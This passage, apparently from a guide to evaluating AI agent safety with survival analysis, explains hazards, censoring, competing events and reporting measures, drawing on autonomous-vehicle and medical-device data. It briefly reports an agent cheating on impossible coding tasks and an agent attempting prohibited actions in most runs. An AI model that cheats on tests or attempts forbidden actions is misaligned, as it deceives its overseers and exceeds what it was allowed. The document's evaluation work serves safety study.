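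Automated vehicles provide one of the few public records of deployed AI systems that cover both repeated events and how much the systems were used. California requires companies to report *disengagements*, when a test car leaves autonomous mode, along with the miles driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. The intervals below are based on their standard errors, which they widened because the monthly counts varied more than chance would predict.

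| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

The ratio of Cruise's disengagement rate to Waymo's fell by about 5% a month, or roughly 70% over the two years. A car normally goes back on the road after a disengagement, so the decline probably didn't come from failure-prone cars dropping out. Cruise's software may have improved faster, but the company may also have changed its routes, its cars or its instructions to safety drivers. Pan and colleagues pooled each company's cars, so their figures can't separate these explanations. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) instead models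 individual cars and uses a gamma frailty term to account for differences between them.

These data also show why a list of incidents is not enough to compare failure rates. Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox but only about a seventh of Zoox's rate per mile. Without the mileage, Waymo would look the worst even though its rate was the lowest. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend using published AI incident reports to classify causes but not to estimate failure rates.

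To estimate how the hazard changes with an installation's age, an evaluator also needs to know how many installations were running at each age. Suppose the number of new installations doubles every month and the hazard is the same at every age. At any time, about half of the installations are in their first month, so about half of the failures occur in those installations. An incident list alone would make new installations look especially dangerous.

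Pan and colleagues say the field still lacks a repository that links agent failures to exposure, such as hours of work or tool calls, and to the version and settings in use. Without such records, we can't tell from a count of failures whether new users encounter more harmful failures than experienced users, or whether long sessions are riskier per step than short ones.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

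Medical device records allow something closer to a survival analysis of deployed AI, because regulators publish the date they cleared each device. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to its recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them by November 2024. The estimated share without a recall was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The chance of a first recall was therefore about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

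The fall could mean that manufacturers fix early faults, but a fixed mixture of devices with different recall risks would produce it too. If 9% of devices had a constant 38% chance of a first recall each year and the rest had none, the shares without a recall after one, three and five years would be 96.6%, 93.1% and 91.8%, almost exactly the published figures.

In that case, a development process that halved every device's yearly risk would appear to raise it in year six, with a hazard ratio of 1.86 instead of the true 0.50. Only 8% of ordinary devices would have had a recall by then, but that 8% would include nine tenths of the risky ones. A gamma frailty with a variance of about 22 fits the published figures nearly as well and gives a ratio of 0.88, which is also far from 0.50.

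In these calculations, fixed differences between devices account for the whole fall in the hazard, which is probably too extreme. Only devices cleared before late 2020 had reached their fifth year by the end of the study, so the hazard would also fall if newer devices were riskier than older ones. Of 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. This percentage is even harder to interpret, because AI devices may be newer on average. If so, more of their follow-up falls in the first year, which would raise the percentage even at a constant hazard.

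Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, modeled recall risk using many device characteristics and a sample with 43 recalls among 903 devices. For a typical device with no clinical study and no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall at 0.42% after 30 days, 2.47% after 180 days and 4.91% after a year. These risks are nearly proportional to time, so the hazard looks roughly constant once the analysis allows for differences between units, as with Proschan's planes.

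However, the model uses information from the future because it treats a safety report as a fixed characteristic of a device, so a report in year three counts from the day of clearance. Some reports are manufacturers' notices of corrective action, which may describe the problem that led to the recall. Using later reports to identify troubled devices will make the model explain more of the fall in the hazard.

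Ren and colleagues also found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. This difference alone would cause little depletion, since about 88% of the riskier devices had not been recalled.

### Who chooses the safeguard and who stays

The sixfold difference between device types matters more because companies can have different mixes of devices from the first day. If one company makes mostly software and another mostly combined devices, their recall rates will differ even if both are equally careful.

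For agents, this imbalance can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is. It may look better because cautious organisations are more likely to buy it, or worse because organisations that give agents access to payments or production servers are more likely to buy it. Suppose 70% of the safeguarded installations in the worked example do risky work, compared with 30% of the others. The monthly failure rates would then start at 14.3% with the safeguard and 13.4% without it, a ratio of 1.07 before any installation has dropped out. Adjusting for the type of work helps, but only as far as the company has recorded it.

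Customers also leave, often because of something the agent did. The table of first and repeated failures shows the bias that results when they leave after a harmful failure, and smaller problems can cause a similar bias. Suppose agents that make many minor mistakes are also more likely to do serious harm, and customers leave after a few minor mistakes. If the safeguard also prevents minor mistakes, the group without it loses more of its high-risk agents, and the safeguard looks less effective than it is.

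Customer departures can bias survival curves as well as hazard ratios. If the customers who left were at higher risk of a harmful failure than those who stayed, the Kaplan-Meier curve overestimates survival, especially for the group that lost more of these customers.

Attrition can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Frequent warnings will annoy the customers whose work triggers them, and many of those customers may be doing risky work. If they switch to another product, the safeguarded group is left with less risky work. The evaluator therefore needs to know why customers left as well as how many did.

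### Observation that starts late

Many logs begin after a system has been in use for some time, perhaps because the company added monitoring later. Installations that failed before then may be missing from the logs, which statisticians call *left truncation*.

The best-known example comes from research on hormone therapy. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) cites a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies in which women who used combined hormones had 0.66 times the coronary heart disease risk of non-users. But the Women's Health Initiative trial initially reported a hazard ratio of 1.29. *Point* attributes much of this contradiction to late entry. Many women in the observational studies were already taking hormones when follow-up began, so most were past the early period in which the trial found the highest risk.

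Researchers reconciled the results in two ways. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* analysed the trial's 16,608 women and 53,054 others whom the same programme had only observed. When the researchers grouped the observed women by how long they had used hormones, the heart disease results agreed with the trial's. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues used the Nurses' Health Study, in which women completed a questionnaire every two years. They treated each questionnaire as the start of a new imaginary trial and included only women who had just begun treatment.

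Late entry does not always bias results this much. *Point* notes that the same observational studies gave roughly correct results for blood clots, strokes and breast cancer, where the hazard ratio never reversed. Late entry also may not explain all of the heart disease results. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covers research from 2000 to 2019, observational studies still show a lower risk of heart attack among hormone users (0.79). The women in the trials were also older and had more underlying illness.

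A company can make the same mistake when it launches a safeguard and compares new customers, who have it, with existing customers, who don't. In the worked example, 10.50% of new safeguarded installations fail in their first month, while unsafeguarded installations that have already lasted five months fail at 5.01%. The ratio is 2.10, so a safeguard that halves every risk appears to double it. Comparing established safeguarded customers (5.87%) with new unsafeguarded ones (21.00%) gives a ratio of 0.28, which exaggerates the benefit.

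Matching customers by time since installation, as in the hormone studies, removes this mismatch but not the selection among survivors, so the month 6 ratio is again 1.17. Agreement between an observational study and a trial in the same late period therefore doesn't show that either measured the treatment's effect on a fixed group of patients.

Late entry can distort even a randomised comparison. Gonçalves and Suzuki, in *Immortal time bias from selection*, imagine a trial in which investigators analyse only patients who survive the first three days. Of all the patients in the trial, 52% of those treated and 82% of those untreated die within a week, a difference of 30 percentage points. Among those who survive three days, the difference is 24 points. The risk ratio is about 0.63 in both cases, so comparing the ratios would not expose the bias. They also prove that each arm's risk approaches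 its correct value as the starting point moves back towards the time of assignment.

A related error, *immortal time bias*, can make a useless treatment look effective. It arises when an analyst counts the time before treatment as treated time, even though the patient had to survive that time to be treated. Suissa describes a study of 22,620 patients leaving hospital with chronic lung disease. The study counted anyone who filled a prescription for inhaled steroids within 90 days as a user from the first day, and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.71.

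Suissa reproduces the result with rounded numbers. Each group has 12,000 patients and 9,000 patient-years of follow-up, with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users. If users started treatment after 45 days on average, 1,500 of their patient-years were untreated. Moving that time to the non-users gives 13.3 deaths per 100 patient-years in both groups, a ratio of 1. When Suissa repeated both analyses on 979 real patients in Saskatchewan, the hazard ratio rose from 0.69 to 1.00.

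For agents, this happens if an analyst counts a customer who switched the safeguard on in month 3 as "safeguarded" from the first day. If a harmful failure ends the installation, such customers can't have had one in their first two months. The bias always favours the safeguard. The analyst can avoid it by counting each customer as unsafeguarded until the day the safeguard starts, though customers who choose to switch it on may still differ from those who don't.

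### Updates during the follow-up

Companies replace the model behind an agent while customers are using it. If an update arrives in June, a customer who joined in January ran the old model for five months, while one who joined in May ran it for one. A hazard plotted against time since installation therefore mixes the two models in proportions that change from month to month.

The simplest way to judge an update is to compare failure rates before and after it, but depletion makes the update look better than it is. Suppose a company gives the unsafeguarded installations a useless update after month 3, and each installation leaves after its first harmful failure. Their average failure rate is 17.2% per month over the first three months and 7.0% over the next three. The rate falls by 59% only because most of the risky installations have already left.

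A model update can raise or lower the hazard ratio between two groups. If safeguarded customers receive a better model sooner, the safeguard will look more effective than it is. If the new model behaves in ways the safeguard's designers did not anticipate, the safeguard becomes weaker because of the update, not because of the installation's age. When customers join at different times, an evaluator can separate the effects of updates and age by comparing installations of the same age on different versions. This still requires both groups to have lost similar customers.

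Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update as a repair, recording the version in use at every failure, and retesting whatever the update affects. Their analysis tracks disengagements by calendar month, so a falling rate may include the effect of many software releases. That rate can help a company decide whether its current product is improving, but it doesn't show whether any single version becomes safer with use.

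### Flags record detection

Records from deployed systems usually show a customer complaint, an alert from a monitor, a recall or a safety driver taking control, rather than the harm itself. Each of these depends on a person or a monitor noticing a problem. Pan and colleagues warn that disengagement counts omit dangerous driving when nobody takes over. Drivers can also take over when nothing bad would have happened, so a company with nervous drivers may look less safe than it is. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a company that fixes faults quietly would appear to have fewer of them.

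Differences in detection are especially likely to bias comparisons of safeguards, because many safeguards also monitor for harm. Suppose 4% of installations without a safeguard and 2% of those with it cause harm in a given month. If the company detects 30% of the harm in the first group and 90% in the second, it records rates of 1.2% and 1.8%. The safeguard halves the harm, but the recorded ratio is 1.5. If the company improves its monitoring only for installations with the safeguard, the ratio will rise over time and the safeguard will seem to become less effective.

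Late detection can instead hide the effects of depletion. If every harm in the worked example came to light three months after it happened, and the installation ran until then, the recorded ratio in month 6 would be the month 3 value of 0.69 rather than the true 1.17, and the evaluator would see much less drift than had occurred. To check for both problems, the company can have reviewers look for harm in a random sample of installations from each group, including those that have never triggered a flag, without telling them which group each installation belongs to.

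## What evaluators should report

People choosing between two agents usually want to know how many episodes will end in harm, how long an agent works before doing harm, or how much harm it does per hour of work. Evaluators can answer each question with a measure that counts every episode that started, so they don't need to compare only the surviving episodes.

### Risk, time and rate

The table gives these measures for the worked example over six blocks, with 1,000 different tasks in each arm.

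| Question | Measure | No safeguard | Safeguard | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many episodes do harm by the deadline? | Cumulative incidence | 53.4% | 39.8% | 13.6 points lower (9.2 to 17.9); ratio 0.75 (0.68 to 0.82) |
| How long do episodes last before harm? | Restricted mean survival time | 4.05 blocks | 4.77 blocks | 0.7 blocks longer (0.6 to 0.9) |
| How often does harm happen per block of running? | Average hazard | 0.132 | 0.083 | Ratio 0.63 (0.56 to 0.72) |

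The safeguard lowers the cumulative incidence of harmful failure within six blocks by about 136 per 1,000 episodes, or about one failure for every seven episodes. Evaluators should report this difference as well as the ratio, because a ratio of 0.75 could also describe a fall from 0.4% to 0.3%.

The safeguard adds about seven steps to the restricted mean. This measure is most useful when lasting longer is valuable in itself, for example when an agent keeps a server running.

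The average hazard, which Uno and Horiguchi proposed in 2023, is the cumulative incidence divided by the restricted mean. Without the safeguard, the average hazard was 0.132 failures per block (534 failures in 4,046 blocks of running time).

*Average Cause-Specific Hazard* (Nabi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simple rate, observed failures divided by observed running time, depends on the pattern of censoring unless the hazard is constant. If a server fault stops a random half of the unsafeguarded episodes after block 2, the simple rate rises from 0.132 to 0.150, because a larger share of the observed running time comes from the dangerous early blocks. The average hazard avoids this problem because both of its parts come from estimated curves. In one of the paper's simulations, where the hazard rose over time, the simple rate was about 4% too low, and more data did not remove the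 error.

These measures describe what happens to the whole pool under each setting, so none of them gives the true ratio of 0.50 for each task. The average hazards have a ratio of 0.63 because tempting tasks account for 39% of the running time with the safeguard and 29% without it. To estimate the effect on individual tasks, an evaluator needs repeated runs or restarts from saved states.

When logs come from episodes without random assignment, evaluators can adjust the average hazard for differences between groups. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* tested six common ways to do this, and all six performed satisfactorily in simulations, though they can adjust only for recorded differences.

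### When the agent finishes first

No episode finishes in the worked example, but most real episodes do. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of a harmful failure and a 20% chance of completing its task. By step 50, nearly every episode has ended, and the cumulative incidence of harm is

(0.02 / 0.22) × (1 − 0.78⁵⁰) = 9.1%.

A Kaplan-Meier analysis that treats completions as censored gives 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 63.6%.

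The 9% is the share of episodes that will do harm in normal use, while the 64% is the risk if agents never finished. Young and colleagues call a difference between arms in the first kind of risk a *total effect*, because it includes any effect the treatment has through the competing event. They call a difference in the second kind a *direct effect*, because it excludes any effect through that event.

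Completion counts as censoring when the analyst estimates the direct effect, because nobody sees what the agent would have done if it had been unable to finish. The analyst then has to assume that finished episodes would have gone on to fail as often as similar episodes that were still running. Completion is not censoring when the analyst estimates the total effect, because we know that a finished episode will never do harm.

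Young and colleagues use the example of infections caught in hospital, where discharge is a competing event. No hospital could keep every recovered patient indefinitely, so the risk of infection without discharge has little practical meaning. For most agent tasks, the risk without the competing event has little practical meaning either. Someone who plans to give an agent an endless queue of work might want the 64%, but testing the agent on such a queue would be a better way to estimate that risk.

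The standard estimator of cumulative incidence with competing events is the Aalen-Johansen estimator. At each step, it multiplies the share of episodes that have not yet ended in any way by the hazard of harm, then adds up the results:

F(t) = S(0) × h(1) + S(1) × h(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h(t).

Here *S* falls with every kind of ending except censoring. In the ten-episode example used earlier to illustrate the Kaplan-Meier method, suppose the episode ending after step 6 finished its task and the one ending after step 10 crashed. The failures at steps 2, 4 and 8 contribute 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. Just before step 13, the estimated share that has not ended is 0.50, and one of the four episodes at risk fails, which adds 0.125. The estimate is therefore 0.525. It would be 0.50 if the episodes ending after steps 6 and 10 had both finished, and 0.56 if both had crashed.

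### Why a faster agent can look safer

The three agents below have the same 2% chance of harm at every step. The fast agent is twice as likely as the slow one to finish at each step. The third finishes at the slow agent's rate but also has a 20% chance of giving up at each step.

| By step 50 | Slow agent | Fast agent | Agent that gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did harm | 9.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Completed the task | 90.9% | 95.2% | 47.6% |
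| Gave up | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Average steps before any ending | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Average hazard of harm per step | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The fast agent does about half as much harm per task as the slow one because it spends less time working. This benefits a customer with a fixed list of tasks, but it doesn't mean the agent behaves more safely at each step. The average hazard shows this because it accounts for working time. With competing events, Nabi and colleagues define it as the cumulative incidence of harm divided by the average time until an episode ends for any reason.

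The agent that gives up does as little harm as the fast one but completes only half as many tasks, which an evaluator who reported only harm would miss. Young and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a prostate cancer drug immediately kills every patient by causing heart disease. The drug appears to protect against prostate cancer because nobody taking it lives long enough to die of it.

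Young and colleagues use a real trial of estrogen therapy as an example. Of 125 patients on a high dose, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Of 127 on placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes. Counting only prostate cancer deaths makes the drug look helpful, but each arm had 89 deaths in total. Combining all deaths hides any shift between causes. Young and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the effect on the competing event, which here is death from other causes. For agents, this means reporting the cumulative incidence of every way an episode can end.

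If completion counts as an ending, the fast agent has a shorter restricted mean, even though finishing sooner is not a fault. The area under the cumulative incidence curve for harm is a better measure of time. It is the average number of steps, up to the horizon, that fall after a harmful failure.

### Completions, budgets and monitors in the log

Task completion is a competing event for harm only if it happens before any harm does. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents that do office-style work, 4,344 of 4,461 unsafe runs (97%) still completed the original task. An evaluator who recorded only how each run ended would count nearly all of these unsafe runs as successes.

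The table suggests how to treat other endings and interruptions.

| What happens | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| The agent does harm | The event of interest, at the step when it happens |
| The agent completes the task | Competing event |
| The agent stops safely or hands over to a person | Competing event, separate from completion |
| A monitor ends the episode | Competing event, separate from the agent's own stops |
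| The episode reaches a step limit fixed in advance | Censoring at that step |
| A token or money budget runs out | Competing event if the deployed agent will have the same budget; otherwise censoring that may be related to risk |
| The server crashes at random | Censoring |
| A safeguard blocks an action and the agent continues | No ending; record the attempt and keep following the episode |

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 102 safety evaluations and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing. Only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome. Recording safe stops matters because giving an agent a way to stop can change its behaviour. Bouke cites a test on impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a person. The test did not record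 those flags as a separate outcome, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from agents stopping.

Censoring at a step limit causes little difficulty if every episode has the same limit. A token budget is harder, because an agent stuck in a loop will use it up sooner and may be more likely to try something risky. Bouke adds that an agent that knows its limit may behave differently as the limit approaches, so results from a 50-step limit may not apply to a 100-step one. Of the 102 evaluations, 90 left it unclear whether the agent knew its limit.

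An evaluator should not censor episodes that a monitor ended, because a useful monitor stops the episodes most likely to do harm. If people normally restart the agent after such a stop, the evaluator should count the restart as part of the same episode.

Evaluators should also log blocked attempts. Bouke cites an evaluation in which the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Reporting only the 3 successes would make the agent look well behaved when the environment had prevented most of the harm.

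### Where hazards remain useful

A hazard measures how likely an episode that has not yet failed is to fail next, which is what an operator watching a running episode wants to know. In the worked example, 5.0% of the unsafeguarded episodes that reach block 6 fail in that block. This is the right figure for deciding how many reviewers to have ready, even though no single task has a hazard of 5%. It does not measure how much switching on the safeguard would help.

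A failure monitor may only be recognising difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that used only facts known before the run began. It scored 0.841, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every failure is ranked above every success. That is about as well as some systems that use the agent's actions. In the worked example, a monitor that used only whether a task was tempting would score 0.92 across all episodes without safeguards, but 0.5 among runs of the same task, so it couldn't identify which run to interrupt.

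Hazards can also describe when failures cluster within one arm. Evaluators can accurately report that 21% of unsafeguarded episodes fail in block 1 and 5% of the remaining ones fail in block 6, provided they also give the number at risk in each block.

Analysts can also use a hazard model to produce survival curves that adjust for differences between groups. *Standardised survival probabilities* (Syriopoulou, Wästerlid and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 2,982 breast cancer patients. Those who had received hormonal therapy were older and had more advanced disease than the others. Ten years after surgery, 26% of them were alive without a relapse, compared with 41% of the others. After adjustment, the hazard ratio changed from 1.33 to 0.76, which favours the therapy.

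The analyst can turn such a model into adjusted curves by predicting each patient's survival with and without treatment, then averaging each set of predictions across patients. Predicting a single curve for an "average" patient is a poor substitute. In the worked example, a task with the average hazard of 21% per block would fail within six blocks 76% of the time, but the pool's true failure rate is 53%.

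Bifenzi and Jacqmin-Gadda also discuss accelerated failure time models, which compare how long each arm takes to reach the same survival level. In the worked example, the safeguarded arm takes 2.1 to 2.3 times as long to reach the survival levels that the other arm reaches after one, three, five and ten blocks. This nearly constant ratio is a better summary than the changing hazard ratio, though neither ratio can rule out that the safeguard's effect really fades.

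### How to describe a ratio that changes

Given the problems that Martinussen and colleagues describe in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, an evaluator should avoid phrases such as "the safeguard wears off after 50 steps" or "the benefit is limited to short tasks" when the evidence is a changing ratio. For block 6 of the worked example, a more accurate description would be:

Block 6 failure rates among episodes that had survived the first five blocks were 5.9% with the safeguard and 5.0% without it. By then, 361 of 1,000 episodes with the safeguard and 509 of 1,000 without it had already failed, so the remaining tasks may differ between the arms. These figures do not show whether the safeguard had become less effective.

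Restarts from saved states can test whether the safeguard has faded. A sensitivity analysis can show only which assumptions would support that claim.

It is also better not to describe a hazard ratio of 0.5 as a safeguard "halving the risk." If the evaluator means risk by a deadline, the ratio of cumulative incidences at that deadline gives the relative risk directly.

### Several runs of each task

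Running each task several times adds information, but runs of the same task are not independent. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, the correlation between outcomes of the same task was 0.48. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times in each condition and found that intervals computed as if every run were independent were typically about 1.5 times too narrow.

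The usual solution is a bootstrap that resamples tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set of tasks.
2. For each drawn task, include all of its runs, in both arms if both arms used it.
3. Recalculate the curves and every reported measure.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Using the same tasks in both arms makes a large difference. The table uses the worked example's failure probabilities, with 1,000 runs per arm in each design.

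| Design | Standard error of the 13.6-point difference |
|---|---|
| 1,000 different tasks per arm, one run each | 2.2 points |
| 200 different tasks per arm, five runs each | 4.1 points |
| The same 200 tasks in both arms, five runs each | 1.5 points |

Treating every run as independent gives 2.2 points for all three designs, which is too small when the arms have different tasks and too large when they share tasks.

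Tasks can be related too, so evaluators should check whether resampling them in groups changes the standard errors. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, 84 tasks shared 11 game environments, and resampling environments instead of tasks increased the standard errors by only 6% on average. If agents work together and can influence one another, the evaluator should resample whole groups of agents.

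A bootstrap over tasks doesn't cover everything that can change between test dates. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran an unchanged system on the same customer-service tasks three days later. The average success rate was the same, but the 95% interval for the change was −7.0 to +7.3 points. The paper therefore treats differences of a few points on those tasks as ordinary variation between runs. Running both arms in the same period at least keeps changes in the model service from affecting only one arm.

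### How many attempts until an unsafe output

Some failures are so rare that most tasks never produce one during testing. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict a lower bound for each prompt on the number of responses a model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. With 90% coverage, the first unsafe response comes at or after the bound for at least 90% of future prompts, apart from a small allowance for chance in the calibration data. If every response to a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the ideal 90% bound is 106 responses, much lower than the average of 1,000.

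The method trains a model to predict these bounds, then calibrates them on other prompts. A prompt can test a bound of 100 only if its budget allows at least 100 responses. If a prompt had a one in four chance of receiving such a budget, it counts four times in the calibration, to represent similar prompts that received less. The method then chooses the highest bounds whose estimated error rate is below 10%.

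The budget can depend on the prompt but not on the responses. If a tester stops early because the answers are starting to look dangerous, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the tested ones. It applies on average across prompts, so a particular kind of prompt could have a much higher error rate.

The same approach could give a lower bound on how many times an agent can attempt a task before its first harmful run. This bound would help set a retry limit, but it would not show when harm occurs within a run.

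### Repeated failures

If a system keeps running after a failure, the first failure is only part of the harm. An evaluator can report the average number of failures per installation that started, and the number of failures per month, mile or 1,000 tool calls of use. The table shows both over six months for the earlier example, in which each arm has 1,000 installations and each installation can fail at most once a month.

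| After a harmful failure | Failures per installation, no safeguard / safeguard | Failures per month of use, no safeguard / safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The installation keeps running | 1.26 / 0.63 | 0.210 / 0.105 |
| Half of the affected customers leave | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.167 / 0.094 |
| All of the affected customers leave | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.132 / 0.083 |

Failures per installation measure total harm, including any reduction that occurs because customers leave. Failures per month of use adjust for length of use, but they also fall when the riskiest customers leave. Evaluators should therefore report departures with either measure. Resampling installations is the best way to calculate intervals, because 50 failures at one customer are much weaker evidence than one failure at each of 50 customers.

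### A short reporting template

The template below uses the worked example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Design | 2,000 tasks, randomly assigned, one run each |
| Failure and clock | First harmful action; ten-step blocks |
| Horizon, fixed in advance | Six blocks |
| Endings per 1,000, no safeguard / safeguard | Harm 534 / 398; still running 466 / 602; completed, gave up, stopped by monitor, out of budget or crashed 0 / 0 |
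| Main result | Harm in 53.4% / 39.8%; difference 13.6 points (9.2 to 17.9); ratio 0.75 (0.68 to 0.82) |
| Time and rate | Mean 4.05 / 4.77 blocks; average hazard 0.132 / 0.083 per block |
| Number at risk at the start of each block | 1,000, 790, 660, 579, 526, 491 / 1,000, 895, 810, 741, 685, 639 |
| Uncertainty | Resampling of tasks |
| Change over time | Curves for both arms; no test of whether the safeguard fades |

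The evaluator should also publish the step-by-step log if possible, including the task, arm, step, event and any blocked attempt. Only 20 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit released such records in full.

### Choosing a horizon, and other costs

All three main measures depend on the horizon.

| Horizon | Harm, no safeguard / safeguard | Difference | Risk ratio | Extra blocks before harm | Ratio of average hazards |
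|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | 42.1% / 25.9% | 16.3 points | 0.61 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 6 blocks | 53.4% / 39.8% | 13.6 points | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 15 blocks | 63.0% / 55.2% | 7.8 points | 0.88 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| 30 blocks | 72.7% / 63.0% | 9.8 points | 0.87 | 2.9 | 0.70 |

By block 15, nearly all the tempting tasks have failed in both arms, so the safeguard has delayed many of those failures without preventing them. The difference in cumulative incidence shrinks even though the safeguard still halves every task's hazard, so a shrinking difference doesn't prove that the safeguard's effect is fading either. The risk ratio can even cross 1, as Zhao, Yan and colleagues found in data from a breast cancer screening trial (*Towards the Revival of Survival Ratio*, 2026).

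Each measure has other drawbacks. Cumulative incidence doesn't reflect when failures happen before the deadline, and the restricted mean changes little when failures are rare. The average hazard is unfamiliar to most readers, and a single average can hide a burst of early failures. Bartlett and colleagues suggest showing the survival curves and several measures when no single number is enough.

Statisticians also disagree about which horizons are valid for the average hazard. Chiba (2025), in *Average Hazard as Harmonic Mean*, argues for using only times at which a failure occurred as horizons. In the original ten-episode example, where two episodes crashed, the last failure is at step 13 and the limit is step 20. The average hazard is 0.059 per step with a horizon of 13 and 0.045 with a horizon of 20. For an evaluator who chose 20 steps in advance, 0.045 is the better answer, because the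 seven steps without a failure after step 13 are also evidence.

Before seeing the results, the evaluator should choose a horizon that matches how long the agent will run in use. If few episodes remain at risk by the end of that horizon, running more episodes is better than shortening the horizon and leaving out the period people care about.
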